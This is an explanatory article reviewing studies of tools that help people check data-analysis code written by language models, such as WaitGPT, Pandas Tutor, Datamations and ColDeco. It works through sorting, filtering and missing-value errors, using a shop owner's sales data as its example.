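Suppose the owner asks for her largest sale, and the amount for order 105 reads "60 EUR" in the file. Pandas then treats the whole column as text, like the salaries in the earlier example. A sort from high to low gives 95, 60 EUR, 40 and 120, and the assistant reports order 102 as the largest. The Sort box shows the right column and direction, with four rows going in and four coming out. The diagram doesn't show that the column is text, because WaitGPT's inserted print statements don't record data types, though adding them would take little work.

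With four rows, the error is visible at a glance. In a table with thousands of orders of up to 5,000 each, the sorted column might begin 999, 998, 997, and the first screen would look correct unless the owner knew that she had made sales above a thousand. The error would be much easier to notice in a sum over the same column, because Pandas joins text end to end and the North's total would come out as "12060 EUR".

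Code can also corrupt values without changing the table's shape. In another of Tian and colleagues' cases, a script meant to tidy a column of app sizes set every column to zero in the rows where the size read "Varies with device". The error surfaced several steps later, when a chart of free and paid apps had a third category called 0, but a zero would have looked ordinary in a column of prices.

Clicking a table node is worth the effort, since seven of the 22 participants in Gu and colleagues' study found problems by examining the tables closely. But inspecting tables has limits, even in tools that go further than WaitGPT. NoteFlow attaches a chart to each table, but Tian and colleagues acknowledge that rounding or a small adjustment can alter the statistics without visibly changing the chart. NoteFlow's table preview shows only the first five rows.

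### Steps that should be there

Without the filter, the script counts the returned order as a sale and more than doubles the North's total. Its diagram has one fewer box but otherwise looks like the correct one. To catch the error, the owner has to know that the file includes returns and that returns aren't sales, and then notice that the filter box is missing. If the script doesn't remove duplicates, the South's total is 40 too high. To suspect this error, she has to know that the export repeats orders or that she made four sales in the period, not five.

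A reader who already has a plan for the analysis is best placed to notice a gap. One of Xie and colleagues' participants had a rough idea of how to process the data and found it easy to compare the diagram with that idea. Someone who relies on the diagram to learn what the analysis should involve has nothing to compare it with.

Most of the errors in that evaluation were omissions. Six of its ten prepared analyses were flawed. Of those six, one lacked a filter, one lacked a grouping condition, and two failed to remove duplicates. The task with the missing filter was the only one on which people did worse with the diagram than with the code.

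An absent box is also ambiguous evidence. WaitGPT's eleven operations don't include the removal of duplicates, so a script that does remove them might produce a Transform box, or no box at all. There is an opposite trap as well:

```python
sold.drop_duplicates()
```

This line creates a table without repeats and then discards it, so `sold` keeps its five rows. With `inplace=True`, the same call would remove the repeats from `sold` itself. Neither version assigns its result to a new name, so the diagram has no assignment link for either. An owner looking for the step may find its box and assume the repeats were removed, but only the row count afterwards shows whether they were.

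### A tidy diagram of the wrong analysis

The owner next asks for the average price. The script divides each amount by its units, which gives prices of 60, 95, 40 and 20, and takes their mean, 53.75. She meant the average over all the units she sold, which is 315 for seven units, or 45 each. The diagram has an Add Column box and an Aggregate box with sensible settings, and no count or value looks odd. The diagram accurately shows an analysis she didn't ask for, and she can reject it only if she knows that the two averages differ and which one she wants.

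The November returns were such a case, since only a reader who expects a count of distinct products would recognize a sum in the Aggregate box as an error. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *ViseGPT* that people with such diagrams must still judge for themselves whether a script meets their requirements. The researchers instead generate tests automatically from the request.

### Code that the parser can't fully draw

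So far the diagram has been complete. In practice, a parser can leave out part of what the code does. A lambda function, for example, is a small unnamed function inside another line of code. A model might write this one for the orders:

```python
sold["amount"] = sold["amount"].apply(lambda a: a * 0.8 if a > 100 else a)
```

It takes 20% off every amount above 100, so order 101 falls from 120 to 96 and the North's total from 180 to 156. WaitGPT labels such a step only "lambda function". The table also keeps the same shape, so the owner would have to open the code or compare the values before and after. One participant in the WaitGPT evaluation said he sometimes asked models for custom lambda functions, so such steps do come up in practice.

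A larger set of operations would reduce the problem but not remove it. PrepBench's set was modelled on Tableau Prep, a commercial visual tool for preparing data, and it includes reshaping and removing duplicates. Even so, 14.4% of the tasks needed a Script box containing ordinary code, mostly to handle awkward text or dates. Programmer-defined functions are just as opaque in NoteFlow, which records the data before and after the call but nothing in between.

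Some settings don't appear in the code. The orders script doesn't specify an inner join, because that is the Pandas default. A parser can display the join type only if somebody has given it a list of defaults. Another participant asked Xie and colleagues what would happen if the model made an error in a parameter that the diagram didn't show. In that case, the user would see a box with no sign of the error.

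Loops and branches cause a different difficulty. WaitGPT assumes that the code runs in a straight line. NoteFlow once drew a node for every pass through a loop, which cluttered the view for an analyst who processed his data group by group. It now keeps only the first and last passes by default, so a fault in the middle of a loop doesn't appear. With branches, a diagram can include steps that never ran:

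```python
if "Status" in orders.columns:
    orders = orders[orders["Status"] == "Delivered"]
```

The column in the owner's file is named `status`, with a lowercase s, so Python skips the filter. *CRABS* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025), a system that maps how data moves through notebooks, combines all possible branches in one graph. A diagram of operations drawn this way would include a Filter box for the skipped line, so the owner would find the step she was looking for even though it never ran.

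SQL queries are written in a different order from the one in which they run. A query begins with SELECT, which names the columns and sums to return, and then names the tables. The database reads the tables first, then filters the rows, groups them, and computes the sums. Xie and colleagues concede that their growing diagram may not suit such languages because the code arrives out of order. A query also runs as one statement, so there is no intermediate table to display unless a program splits the query into steps.

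A diagram of a SQL query needs the query's parts in execution order, so that every table comes before its columns. *Bridging Textual and Tabular Data for Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2020) rearranged its training queries this way for a system that translates questions into SQL. *Query and Conquer* (2025) uses a newer form of SQL from Google's BigQuery database, in which a query can start with the table and each step takes a table and produces another. Code in that form would fit a dataflow diagram about as well as Pandas does.

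The correct workflows in PrepBench have a median of about 20 operations and a maximum of 69. WaitGPT would also add nodes for the named tables, so even a typical workflow would exceed the 16 nodes of the largest diagram in the WaitGPT evaluation. At that size the user has to scroll, and a missing filter is even harder to notice. NoteFlow reduces crowding by letting the user follow one chart through the notebook and collapsing every node where that chart stays the same. This works well for someone who knows which column to follow.

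### When the diagram itself is wrong

If a parser error leaves out a filter that the code contains, the owner raises a false alarm and may ask the model to repair working code. A parser error can also make the diagram show a filter that never took effect, and she then accepts a wrong total with more confidence than she would have had without a diagram. In PrepBench's small study, 16 people judged analyses correctly more often from workflow boxes than from code (85.4% against 72.9%), but such a benefit depends on an accurate diagram.

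Xie and colleagues did not measure how much code their rules cover, partly because few collections of model-written analysis code existed at the time. Python is a difficult language for such rules. *PyFlow* (2026), a framework for analysing Python programs without running them, attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of a type system that would determine which function a call refers to. Tian and colleagues also expect to revise their rules whenever Pandas changes its functions.

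The CRABS results give some idea of how often automatically built graphs are wrong. Li and colleagues traced by hand how data passed between the cells of 50 popular notebooks, then tried to recover the same graphs automatically. Cautious syntax analysis produced a perfect graph for 42% of the notebooks. GPT-4o alone did so for 26% and sometimes invented variables. When the parser settled the clear cases and the model answered yes-or-no questions about the rest, the figure rose to 74%. WaitGPT's rules encode more knowledge of Pandas than the CRABS parser does, so they should do better on ordinary table operations. But the CRABS figures may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues excluded notebooks with unclear use of variables and had to inspect 104 to find their 50.

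One remedy is to check the parse by running it. PrepBench's graphs are executable, so a program can run the code and the graph on the same data and compare the results. If the code gives 135 for the South and the graph gives 175, the owner should see a warning instead of a diagram. Matching results don't prove that the graph represents the code correctly, because the graph could omit a filter that happens to remove no rows from this particular file. The check also can't detect a mistake that the code and the graph share.

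The same test shows how well models can draw the graph themselves. Given correct code, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1-Codex, produced a correct graph in 67.7% of PrepBench's tasks. Most of the failures were graphs that would not run, while graphs that ran but gave a different answer never exceeded 13% for any model. A graph that won't run is fairly harmless, since the interface can fall back on the code. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. Xu and colleagues suggest having a program derive the graph from the code and the model supply missing settings and readable notes, much like the division of labour in CRABS.

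Another remedy is to record operations as they happen. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a wrapper around Pandas that intercepts every operation that creates or changes a dataframe. The recording contains only steps that ran, so it would omit the skipped filter and include every pass through a loop. It would not show what happens inside a lambda function, although comparing the table before and after would reveal that 120 had become 96. The drawback is that the wrapper depends on one library's internals, a dependence Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid.

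They propose instead that the model write a list of operations alongside its code, so the diagram would no longer depend on Python and Pandas. This has the same weakness as Alex's written explanation, since nothing would force the list and the code to match. A list that includes "remove returned orders" beside code that doesn't remove them would be worse than no list, so this design needs the execution check more than one based on a parser.

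The mismatch between diagram and code disappears if the program consists of the operations shown in the diagram. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) argues that a model should call named operations instead of writing scripts for ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data. A user who can't read a 40-line script can still follow a plan such as extracting the friction on a wing's upper surface and finding where it crosses zero. However, the model can then do only what somebody has built an operation for. In *Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the user draws the dataflow graph and the model writes the code for each box, so no parser has to recover the graph. The user still has to check that the code inside each box matches its label.

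## What did people catch with WaitGPT that they missed in the code?

Xie and colleagues tested WaitGPT with 12 people, who each judged ten prepared analyses, five with the diagram and five with only the code. Six of the ten contained an error. People recognised a faulty analysis as wrong 24 times out of 36 with the diagram and 21 times out of 36 with only the code. The whole difference came from one task, in which the script sorted a column stored as text. Five of six people caught that error with the diagram, compared with two of six with only the code. On the other five faulty analyses, people caught the error 19 times out of 30 either way.

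### How the study worked

The participants were postgraduates aged 23 to 30, in fields from databases to computational sociology. On average they rated their skill in data analysis at 3.67 out of 5 and their familiarity with Pandas at 3.5. Five had used ChatGPT to analyse more than 20 datasets, and four had used it on fewer than five. Most could probably follow the scripts, so we can't infer much from their results about people who know no Python, who ought to benefit most from a diagram.

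The tasks used two public tables from Kaggle, one about employees' pay (tasks A1 to A6) and one about flight prices (B1 to B4). Xie and colleagues based the questions on two benchmarks, ARCADE and Text2Analysis, and fixed the prompts so that everybody saw the same first answer from the model. Participants then decided whether the code had errors. Four of the errors came from the study by Gu and colleagues. After the ten tasks, participants freely explored the lecturer's student data, which produced comments but no scores.

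The baseline was the same program without the diagram. It showed the Python code with ordinary colour highlighting and a comment explaining each line.

Xie and colleagues randomly split the participants into two groups of six. Group I had only the code for A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2, and the diagram for the other five tasks. Group II had the reverse. So on every task, six people had the diagram and six others had only the code.

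### The score on each task

The paper gives a success rate for each task but no totals, so the totals in this table are computed from those rates. With six people per condition, 83% means five people and 33% means two.

| Task | Error in the script | Lines of code | Correct with diagram | Correct with code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Sorts a column stored as text | 14 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| A2 | Lacks a grouping condition | 5 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
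| A4 | Lacks a filter | 10 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A5 | Doesn't remove duplicates | 24 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| B2 | Doesn't remove duplicates | 25 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| B4 | Aggregates the wrong way | 10 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Faulty tasks** | | | **24 of 36** | **21 of 36** |
| A3 | None | 47 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A6 | None | 21 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| B1 | None | 29 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| B3 | None | 25 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
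| **Sound tasks** | | | **24 of 24** | **23 of 24** |

Of the 120 verdicts, 28 were wrong. All but one of those were cases of overreliance, in which someone accepted a faulty analysis. In the other, someone rejected a sound one. Even with the diagram, people accepted a third of the faulty analyses. The results on the sound analyses add little, because a person who approved everything would have scored 24 out of 24 on them, but they do show that the diagram caused no false alarms.

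Xie and colleagues conclude that WaitGPT could improve error detection, noting that its success rate was at least as high as the baseline's on every task except A4. However, the two rates were equal on six of the ten tasks. Three more people succeeded with WaitGPT than with the baseline on A1, and one more did on each of B1 and B2.

The WaitGPT paper reports no significance test on the success rates. For A1, Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives a p-value of 0.24, so if the diagram made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still turn up about one time in four. A1 also has the widest gap of the ten, which makes it the one most likely to be partly due to luck. This doesn't prove that the diagram is useless, because six people per condition are too few to reliably detect even a fairly large improvement.

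### Did the diagram or the table catch the text sort?

A1 is probably the salary case from the project page, where the error shows in the sorted table but not in the Sort box. Xie and colleagues attribute the high score on A1 to how convenient it was to inspect data tables, and one participant was glad "to access the table right away".

The baseline had neither the diagram nor the tables that open when users click the diagram's boxes, so the study did not test their effects separately. Code with the tables beside it might have done just as well on A1, but testing that would require a third version of the interface.

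The interface that Gu and colleagues built, with code and tables side by side, came close to that third version. In 41 of the 52 workflows, people following the assistant's steps used the data to support what they read, though some distrusted tables whose origin they couldn't trace. A diagram could plausibly help here by linking the box for each step to its data. One of Xie and colleagues' participants described the diagram as a navigation aid for the code, and another called it an "information hub". On that reading, the diagram made people more likely to open the right table, where they could see the error.

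The study collected data that could test this. For each task, the facilitator noted whether the participant had examined the data and whether they had opened the code panel, but Xie and colleagues don't report these observations. If the five people who caught the text sort had opened the table and the sixth hadn't, that would be decent evidence that the table helped.

In interviews with 18 visualisation practitioners, *Vibe Analysis* (2026) found that only two checked a model's work by looking through the code. Five spot-checked a few data points, five (perhaps including some of the same people) compared descriptive statistics such as the minimum and maximum, and three went back to the raw data. If those habits are typical, commented code is a weak baseline, since many people would look at the data with or without a diagram.

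### Errors of omission

In four of the six faulty tasks, the script left something out. Across those four, people gave 14 correct verdicts out of 24 with the diagram and the same number out of 24 with the code.

A4, where the script lacked a filter, is the only task on which the baseline did better. The question asked for the ten employees with the highest current salary, and the script didn't exclude people on leave. Xie and colleagues write that many participants failed to notice, but their reported rates work out to three of the 12, two with the diagram and one with the code. A missing box is easy to overlook, but a difference of one person is too small to show a weakness in diagrams, and the B2 result doesn't show a strength either.

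Whether A4 contains an error also depends on how one reads the question. People on leave usually still have a salary, so a participant could notice the missing filter and reasonably decide that the answer was fine. The word "currently" was the only hint that the filter mattered.

People had more trouble noticing that the code failed to remove duplicates. They caught this 7 times out of 12 with the diagram and 6 out of 12 with the code. The flight version, B2, seems to resemble a question in Gu and colleagues' study where the assistant counted rows in a bookings table instead of distinct flight codes. A user with that table open can see repeated codes, but only if she checks the right column and knows that each row is a booking rather than a flight. Access to the table helped much less here than with the sort, probably because a badly sorted column is wrong at the top, where people tend to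 look, while duplicates can be far apart.

In A2, the script lacked a grouping condition, and half the participants missed it, whichever interface they used. The script had five lines, and its diagram had two table boxes and three operation boxes, so the diagram had little to simplify.

Three participants said the diagram was more useful for long code, because it fit on the screen when the script did not. The study couldn't test this, since its longest scripts were correct. The faulty scripts averaged about 15 lines and the correct ones about 31. Nobody had to find an error in the 47-line script, where a diagram might have helped.

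The remaining error, in B4, was a wrong aggregation, and five of six people caught it in each condition. Gu and colleagues had a similar flight question that called for average fares at each time of day, but the assistant compared the cheapest single fares. If B4 repeats that mistake, a reader who knows what the question requires can see it in either the code or the Aggregate box.

### One group was stronger

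Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider expertise when assigning people to groups, and the success rates suggest that this affected the results. Group II got 25 of its 36 verdicts on faulty tasks right, and Group I got 20. Group II also did at least as well as Group I on all ten tasks, whichever interface it was using. The gap between the groups (five verdicts) is larger than the gap between the interfaces (three).

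The difference in strength between the groups probably has little effect on the overall totals, because each group judged three faulty tasks with the diagram and three with the code. It could still affect the results for single tasks. On A1, the stronger group had the diagram, which may explain some of the five-to-two result. On A4, the stronger group had the code, which may explain why the baseline did better.

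Splitting the results by group also shows how uneven the benefit was:

| Group | Faulty tasks, with diagram | Faulty tasks, with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Group I | 12 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Group II | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

Each row compares different tasks, so the effect of the interface can't be separated from the difficulty of the tasks. Still, the results may mean that the diagram helps weaker analysts, the people these tools are meant for, and does little for stronger ones. The study can't confirm this because Xie and colleagues don't break down the scores by skill.

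### Time

Xie and colleagues write that WaitGPT took less time on A1, A2 and the flight tasks. Their own measurements support this for A1 and A2, but among the flight tasks only B1 was faster with the diagram. The figures are average seconds per task, rounded:

| Task | With diagram | With code only |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 66 | 137 |
| A2 | 88 | 103 |
| A3 | 154 | 152 |
| A4 | 87 | 93 |
| A5 | 93 | 88 |
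| A6 | 144 | 96 |
| B1 | 142 | 160 |
| B2 | 243 | 222 |
| B3 | 185 | 177 |
| B4 | 213 | 139 |
| **Mean of the ten** | **141** | **136** |

Overall, people were no faster with the diagram. Its one large advantage was again on A1, where they took half as long as with the code. On B4, they took over a minute longer with the diagram and reached the same number of correct verdicts. Xie and colleagues explain that participants who looked at the diagram and then also read the code needed time for both.

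Individual times varied a lot for B4 with the diagram, with a mean of 213 seconds and a standard deviation of 146, so one slow person could move the average considerably. The facilitator recorded both how long people took to notice a problem and how long they took to reach a verdict, but the paper gives only one duration per task. We can't tell whether the diagram helped people spot a problem early and then spend the rest of the time confirming it.

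### The ratings

The participants' opinions were far more one-sided than their scores. For each interface, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. With the diagram, they reported less mental and physical demand, a better emotional state and better performance (all p < 0.001). The differences in effort (p = 0.010) and time pressure (p = 0.050) were weaker. With only 12 people, a test comparing each person's two ratings can give a p-value below 0.001 only if almost everyone leans the same way.

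When rating their own performance, nearly all participants thought they had done better with the diagram, but Group II had correctly judged one more faulty analysis with the code than with the diagram.

Ten of the 12 also reported more confidence that the result was correct. More confidence is useful when the analysis is correct, but the same people accepted 12 faulty analyses out of 36 while using the diagram. The study's data can't show whether the confident people were the accurate ones, because participants were asked about the interface as a whole and not about each verdict.

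On a separate questionnaire, WaitGPT had a higher median rating than the baseline on all six questions, which covered understanding the analysis, checking and correcting the code, and staying engaged. Participants found the diagram easy to understand (median 6.5 out of 7) and easy to use (median 6). In the interviews, all 12 said it made the code easier to understand and verify. Eight complained that long code strained their memory, and eight liked working on a single box instead of sending a new chat message.

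One participant liked that the diagram "strips off unimportant details", but in A1 the answer depended on the column's data type, which the diagram leaves out. Another said GPT's code looked so neat that it made him "lose caution for logical errors". A neat diagram could have the same effect.

### Limits of the study

Xie and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their sample was small and may not represent analysts in general. The baseline highlighted Python syntax but not the key operations, which may have biased participants towards WaitGPT. The researchers prompted participants to look at the diagram, so the study doesn't show how often people would do so unasked. Every session also opened with a presentation of the new design, so the ratings may reflect response bias, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want.

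The participants also had more reason to suspect errors than people usually do. Six of the ten analyses were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them while a facilitator watched. People have less reason to look closely when most answers are right.

The study left two of WaitGPT's main intended benefits largely unmeasured. Xie and colleagues wanted users to step in while the model was still writing, but they don't report how often anybody caught an error before the script was finished. They also wanted users to repair single steps. Participants liked this feature, but no task tested whether they could correct a wrong analysis, or whether they did so more often than people who asked ChatGPT for a fix.

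The WaitGPT study used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024, which OpenAI has since retired. Current models are much better, so the share of faulty answers to questions this simple should be lower today. Newer models still fail on harder questions. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, which tests models on large government datasets, even the best model had low accuracy, with or without an agent that could revise its own code. Newer models also write longer scripts and run them over many steps, but no faulty script in the WaitGPT study was longer than 25 lines.

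## How else can the data between two steps be shown?

WaitGPT clearly succeeded only on the task with the badly sorted column, where people could see the error in the table but not in the diagram. Other tools show the data between steps more directly, with animations, arrows, small pictures, sample rows or extra spreadsheet columns. Researchers built most of them in 2021 and 2022 to explain code written by people. The studies of those tools mostly measured whether people understood correct code, which is easier than finding a mistake in code that looks fine. The main exception is ColDeco, a 2023 tool for inspecting code written by a language model. The ColDeco study asked people to judge faulty results.

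### A mean that skips the blanks

A grouped mean with missing values is a good test of these tools, because a diagram of operations reveals little about it. Suppose the shop owner asks for the average refund per order in each region. Her file leaves the refund blank when she paid none:

| order | region | refund |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | North | 10 |
| 202 | North | 20 |
| 203 | North | |
| 204 | South | 30 |
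| 205 | South | |
| 206 | South | |

The model writes one line:

```python
averages = orders.groupby("region")["refund"].mean()
```

A blank here means a refund of zero. Refunds in each region total 30 over three orders, so both averages should be 10. But pandas leaves missing values out of a mean, so it divides the North's 30 by two and the South's 30 by one. The resulting averages of 15 and 30 make the South seem to cost her twice as much.

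In a WaitGPT diagram, the Group box would show `region`, the Aggregate box would show a mean of `refund`, and six rows would become two, all as she asked. The script lacks a step that fills the blanks with zeros, but she would look for one only if she knew about the blanks. Skipping blanks would be correct for customer ratings, because a customer who left no rating didn't give a zero.

### Animation

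*Datamations* (Pu, Kross and colleagues, 2021) turns analysis code written in the statistical language R into an animation. In the version for charts, each row of the table is a dot. Grouping separates the dots into clusters, filtering removes some of them, and averaging collapses each cluster into a single point. The program derives these movements from the code, so mistakenly averaging before grouping changes the animation too.

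Pu and colleagues tested the animations on more than 1,200 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants saw results from an invented salary survey of 100 people. Overall, people with master's degrees earned more than people with PhDs, but within industry and within academia the PhDs earned more. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happened because most people with master's degrees worked in industry, which paid better.

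Some participants saw only the final figures, and others also saw animations of how the figures came about. Everybody then answered whether both results could be right and, after learning that they were, chose an explanation from eight options. One experiment used charts and the other used tables:

| Question | Final figures only | With animation |
|---|---|---|
| Charts: could both be right? | 47% | 61% |
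| Charts: why? | 47% | 68% |
| Tables: could both be right? | 52% | 60% |
| Tables: why? | 51% | 49% |

The gains with charts were large and very unlikely to be due to chance. With tables, the gain on the first question was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 on a one-sided test), and there was no gain on the second. Pu and colleagues suspect that the table cells became too small to read once the animation zoomed out to show every row.

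The people who saw animations also had more information than the others, so, as Pu and colleagues acknowledge, a few still pictures or a paragraph of text might have worked just as well. Several participants wanted to pause or rewind. *Urania* (2023) uses the same kind of animation to explain a computer's answers to plain-language questions, which is closer to using a chat assistant.

### Arrows between rows

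Pandas Tutor is a free website, launched in 2021, that draws the table before and after each step of Pandas code. Lau, Kross and colleagues made it for teachers who had been drawing such pictures by hand (*Teaching Data Science by Visualizing Data Table Transformations*, 2023). When the code sorts a table, arrows run from each row's old position to its new one. When the code groups rows, each group gets a colour. For a join, the two input tables appear side by side and matching rows share a colour, so a reader can look for unmatched rows.

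If a table is too big for the screen, Pandas Tutor shows 12 rows and 8 columns. It favours the data the step works on and takes a few rows from each group. Users can drag a handle to reveal more. Lau and colleagues had to write the tracking code for each Pandas function by hand. They considered tracing the rows automatically but decided this might produce inaccurate diagrams.

*How Novices Use Program Visualizations to Understand Code that Manipulates Data Tables* (Wu, Zheng and Lau, 2025) reports a test of Pandas Tutor with 17 undergraduates who had taken only one course that used Pandas. The researchers built the tool into the students' notebooks because students in a pilot study had struggled to move their data to its website. Each student explained six pieces of code in plain English, using Pandas Tutor for some of the pieces and an ordinary notebook for the rest.

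| Average per task | Pandas Tutor | Ordinary notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.67 |
| Minutes | 4.91 | 4.75 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.24 |

The students were more confident with the diagrams but no more accurate, much like the participants in the WaitGPT study. Wu and colleagues note that their sample was too small to establish any of these differences.

The observations of what students did are more informative. In the ordinary notebook, almost none of them looked at the intermediate tables, although they believed that doing so would help. They thought it was too much work to split the code, print each result and then undo the changes. Few users are likely to ask for the intermediate state if an assistant shows it only on request.

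### Pictures of operations

Somnus, a research prototype, shows each operation as a glyph, or small picture. Xiong, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Scripts of Data Wrangling with Somnus*, designed 23 glyphs for operations such as deleting rows, splitting a column or combining two tables. Each glyph shows a miniature table before the operation, an arrow and a miniature table after it, with a few real column names and values from the data. The glyphs sit along the lines of a node-link diagram in which the boxes represent tables.

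Somnus runs the code and sometimes has to compare the tables before and after a step to work out what the step did, because one function can have several effects. In R, for example, `select` can delete columns or only reorder them.

A glyph can also reveal a default setting that the code doesn't mention. In an example by Xiong and colleagues, a script is meant to put iPhone sales and revenue side by side. It calls the Pandas function `concat` without specifying a direction, so Pandas stacks one table under the other. A box listing the settings in the code would omit the direction, but the glyph shows the stacking.

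To test the design, Xiong and colleagues recruited 20 people who could program but had never written R. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about R code, using either the glyphs or written descriptions in the style of Trifacta, a commercial data-preparation tool. An answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked every correct option. Participants got 85% right with the glyphs and 61% with the text. On questions about a single function, the scores were 75% and 44%, and participants opened the documentation or the data tables much less often with the glyphs (0.6 times against 2.15).

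This is a good result against a reasonable baseline, because the researchers removed the written descriptions from the glyphs to test the pictures alone. One participant explained that they could learn from the text that the function performed a left join, but not how a left join works. The questions were about what the code did to the tables, such as whether the number of rows changed, so a person could answer all of them and still not notice that a script calculates the wrong thing.

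Text also has some advantages. When a filter has two conditions, the glyph can't show whether a row must meet both or only one. Two participants suggested combining the pictures with text.

### Boxes for each call, and a few chosen rows

*Unravel* (Shrestha, Barik and Parnin, 2021) deals with method chains, which don't keep their intermediate tables. It gives each call in the chain a summary box with the call's main settings and the size of its table. Users can drag a step to another position or switch it off. Switching off a step is a useful check on generated code. For example, if a total stays the same without a filter, either no row needed removing or the filter doesn't work. But Xie and colleagues point out that Unravel requires some coding skill.

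*Smallset Timelines* (2022) presents a tool that shows a few rows of a dataset at several points while it is being prepared. It chooses rows that the steps affect and marks what changed, so a reader can see, for example, that a blank cell in one snapshot is filled in the next. The tool works with R and Python scripts, but the paper leaves joins for later work.

The script's author has to add a few structured comments and captions. A language model could write both for its own code. If the model misread a question, its captions could repeat the error, as the explanation that misled Alex did, but the rows in the snapshots would still come from the data.

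### Helper columns and summary rows

ColDeco is an Excel add-in for people who never see the code. The user describes a new column in ordinary English, a language model writes Pandas code for it, and the values appear in the spreadsheet. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who wants a column of people's initials. The first few rows look right, but initials are missing for the two people, out of 11, who have no middle name.

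The analyst can expand the new column into helper columns, which hold the values of its parts. One helper column contains the first and middle initials joined together, and another contains the last initial. No last initials are missing, but the joined column is empty for two people. She expands that column and sees that the code failed to find a middle initial for them, which left every value built from it empty too.

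ColDeco also picks out summary rows. It tags each value in a row according to whether it is missing, empty text, true, positive, or one of a small set of categories. It then groups the rows that have the same tags and shows one example from each group with the group's size. For the initials, it shows one group of nine rows and one of two. This lets the user see that some rows behave differently without scrolling through the table.

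Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 spreadsheet users to judge four generated columns each, with seven minutes per column. Two of the columns were correct, and two had bugs that affected a few rows. Everybody had summary rows and a written description, and each person had helper columns for two of the four tasks. Nobody worked without ColDeco, because the researchers assumed that any inspection tool would be better than none. The study therefore can't show how much ColDeco helped compared with a plain spreadsheet.

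Participants judged the sound columns correctly 43 times out of 48, but the faulty ones only 20 times out of 48. In the other 28 faulty cases, they gave the wrong verdict 12 times and ran out of time 16 times. The faulty tasks were also harder, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Helper columns did not improve these results. One faulty column was supposed to mark TV shows that were either very popular or highly rated by many voters. Two of 12 people judged it correctly with helper columns, compared with seven of 12 without them, though the difference may be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). The bug was in the last branch of a series of conditions, and users had to expand the column four times to reach it. Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that this overwhelmed people who had just learned the tool. They also blame the time limit, which may be right, but the study didn't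 test a longer one. They give a "tentative yes" on whether people can find errors with ColDeco.

Participants still rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for inspecting values, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". On the TV task, however, participants with helper columns were less confident in their verdicts than those without them. This is preferable to the result with Pandas Tutor, where confidence rose but accuracy did not.

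### Showing how a question was read

All of these tools show what the code did to the data, but some errors start earlier, in how the question is worded or interpreted. For a system that answers questions with charts, *XNLI* (2023) shows which columns the system chose, which analytical task it inferred, and how it matched the data to the parts of the chart. The user can change any of these choices with on-screen controls and gets hints on rewording the question. With the November returns, an interface like this could have shown Alex that the system had chosen to sum the quantity column.

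In a user study, people worked more accurately and efficiently with XNLI. However, Xie and colleagues note that XNLI explains a traditional system with a limited set of tasks. A language model that writes its own script is not limited to a fixed set of tasks, so its choices are harder to list in advance.

Researchers have since built many systems that combine language models with interactive charts. Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 of them in *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* and found gaps in how researchers evaluate such systems.

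### The refund average in three forms

The refund example shows how much the form of display matters. The table below is based on the tools' published designs, not on runs of the tools. Datamations works with R code, and R by default returns a missing value for the mean of data with missing values, so the comparison assumes code that skips them. ColDeco only handles new columns, so the average would have to appear in a new column beside every order.

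| Form | With six orders | With thousands of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Animation (Datamations) | The South starts with three dots, but only one has a refund to place it on the chart | Easy to notice if most refunds are blank, hard if a few are |
| Colours and arrows (Pandas Tutor) | Three South rows share a colour, and two of them have no refund | The blanks appear only if they are among the 12 rows on the screen |
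| Summary rows (ColDeco) | Four groups, for orders with and without a refund in each region | The same four groups, with their sizes |

In a small table, any of the three would let the owner see that the South's average of 30 comes from a single order. In a large table, summary rows work best because ColDeco chooses them for their differences. A Somnus glyph would be less useful here because it shows randomly sampled values. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an average in a glyph may not match the numbers next to it, so a reader can't check the arithmetic.

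Another option is a data profile, which summarises each column. The side panel that Gu and colleagues built does this with charts. A profile that counts missing values would show that half of the refunds are blank. But it describes the whole column, so the owner wouldn't learn that the South has twice as many blanks as the North unless the tool also made a profile for each region.

She still has to know that a blank means zero. The problem is harder if the file uses a number to stand for "no refund", because Pandas then includes that number in the mean. Wu and colleagues warn that such placeholders are common and that averaging them raises no error. ColDeco would put those orders in a separate group if the number were -1, because it isn't positive, but would group them with the real refunds if it were 999.

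## Does an editable plan or graph help people catch errors?

The refund averages went wrong because the code skipped the blanks, and the owner could see the blanks only after the code had run. An assistant could instead list how it plans to treat each column and let her change the list before it writes any code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two systems that work this way. Their users felt more in control than users of an ordinary chat, but the study found no significant difference in how often they missed errors.

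### A picture of the code or its source

WaitGPT's diagram shows a script that the model has already written, and changing a setting in a box only edits that script. In other systems, the user edits a plan or graph first, and the model then writes code to match it.

In an editable plan, users can write requirements, such as "count a blank refund as zero", that a diagram of the finished code can't supply. But the model can still write code that doesn't follow the plan. A plan that reads "average refund per order, by region" looks right even if the code skips blank refunds and returns 15 and 30 instead of 10 and 10.

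### Phasewise and Stepwise

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built both systems on GPT-4 Turbo. In both, the user chooses a data file and types a question.

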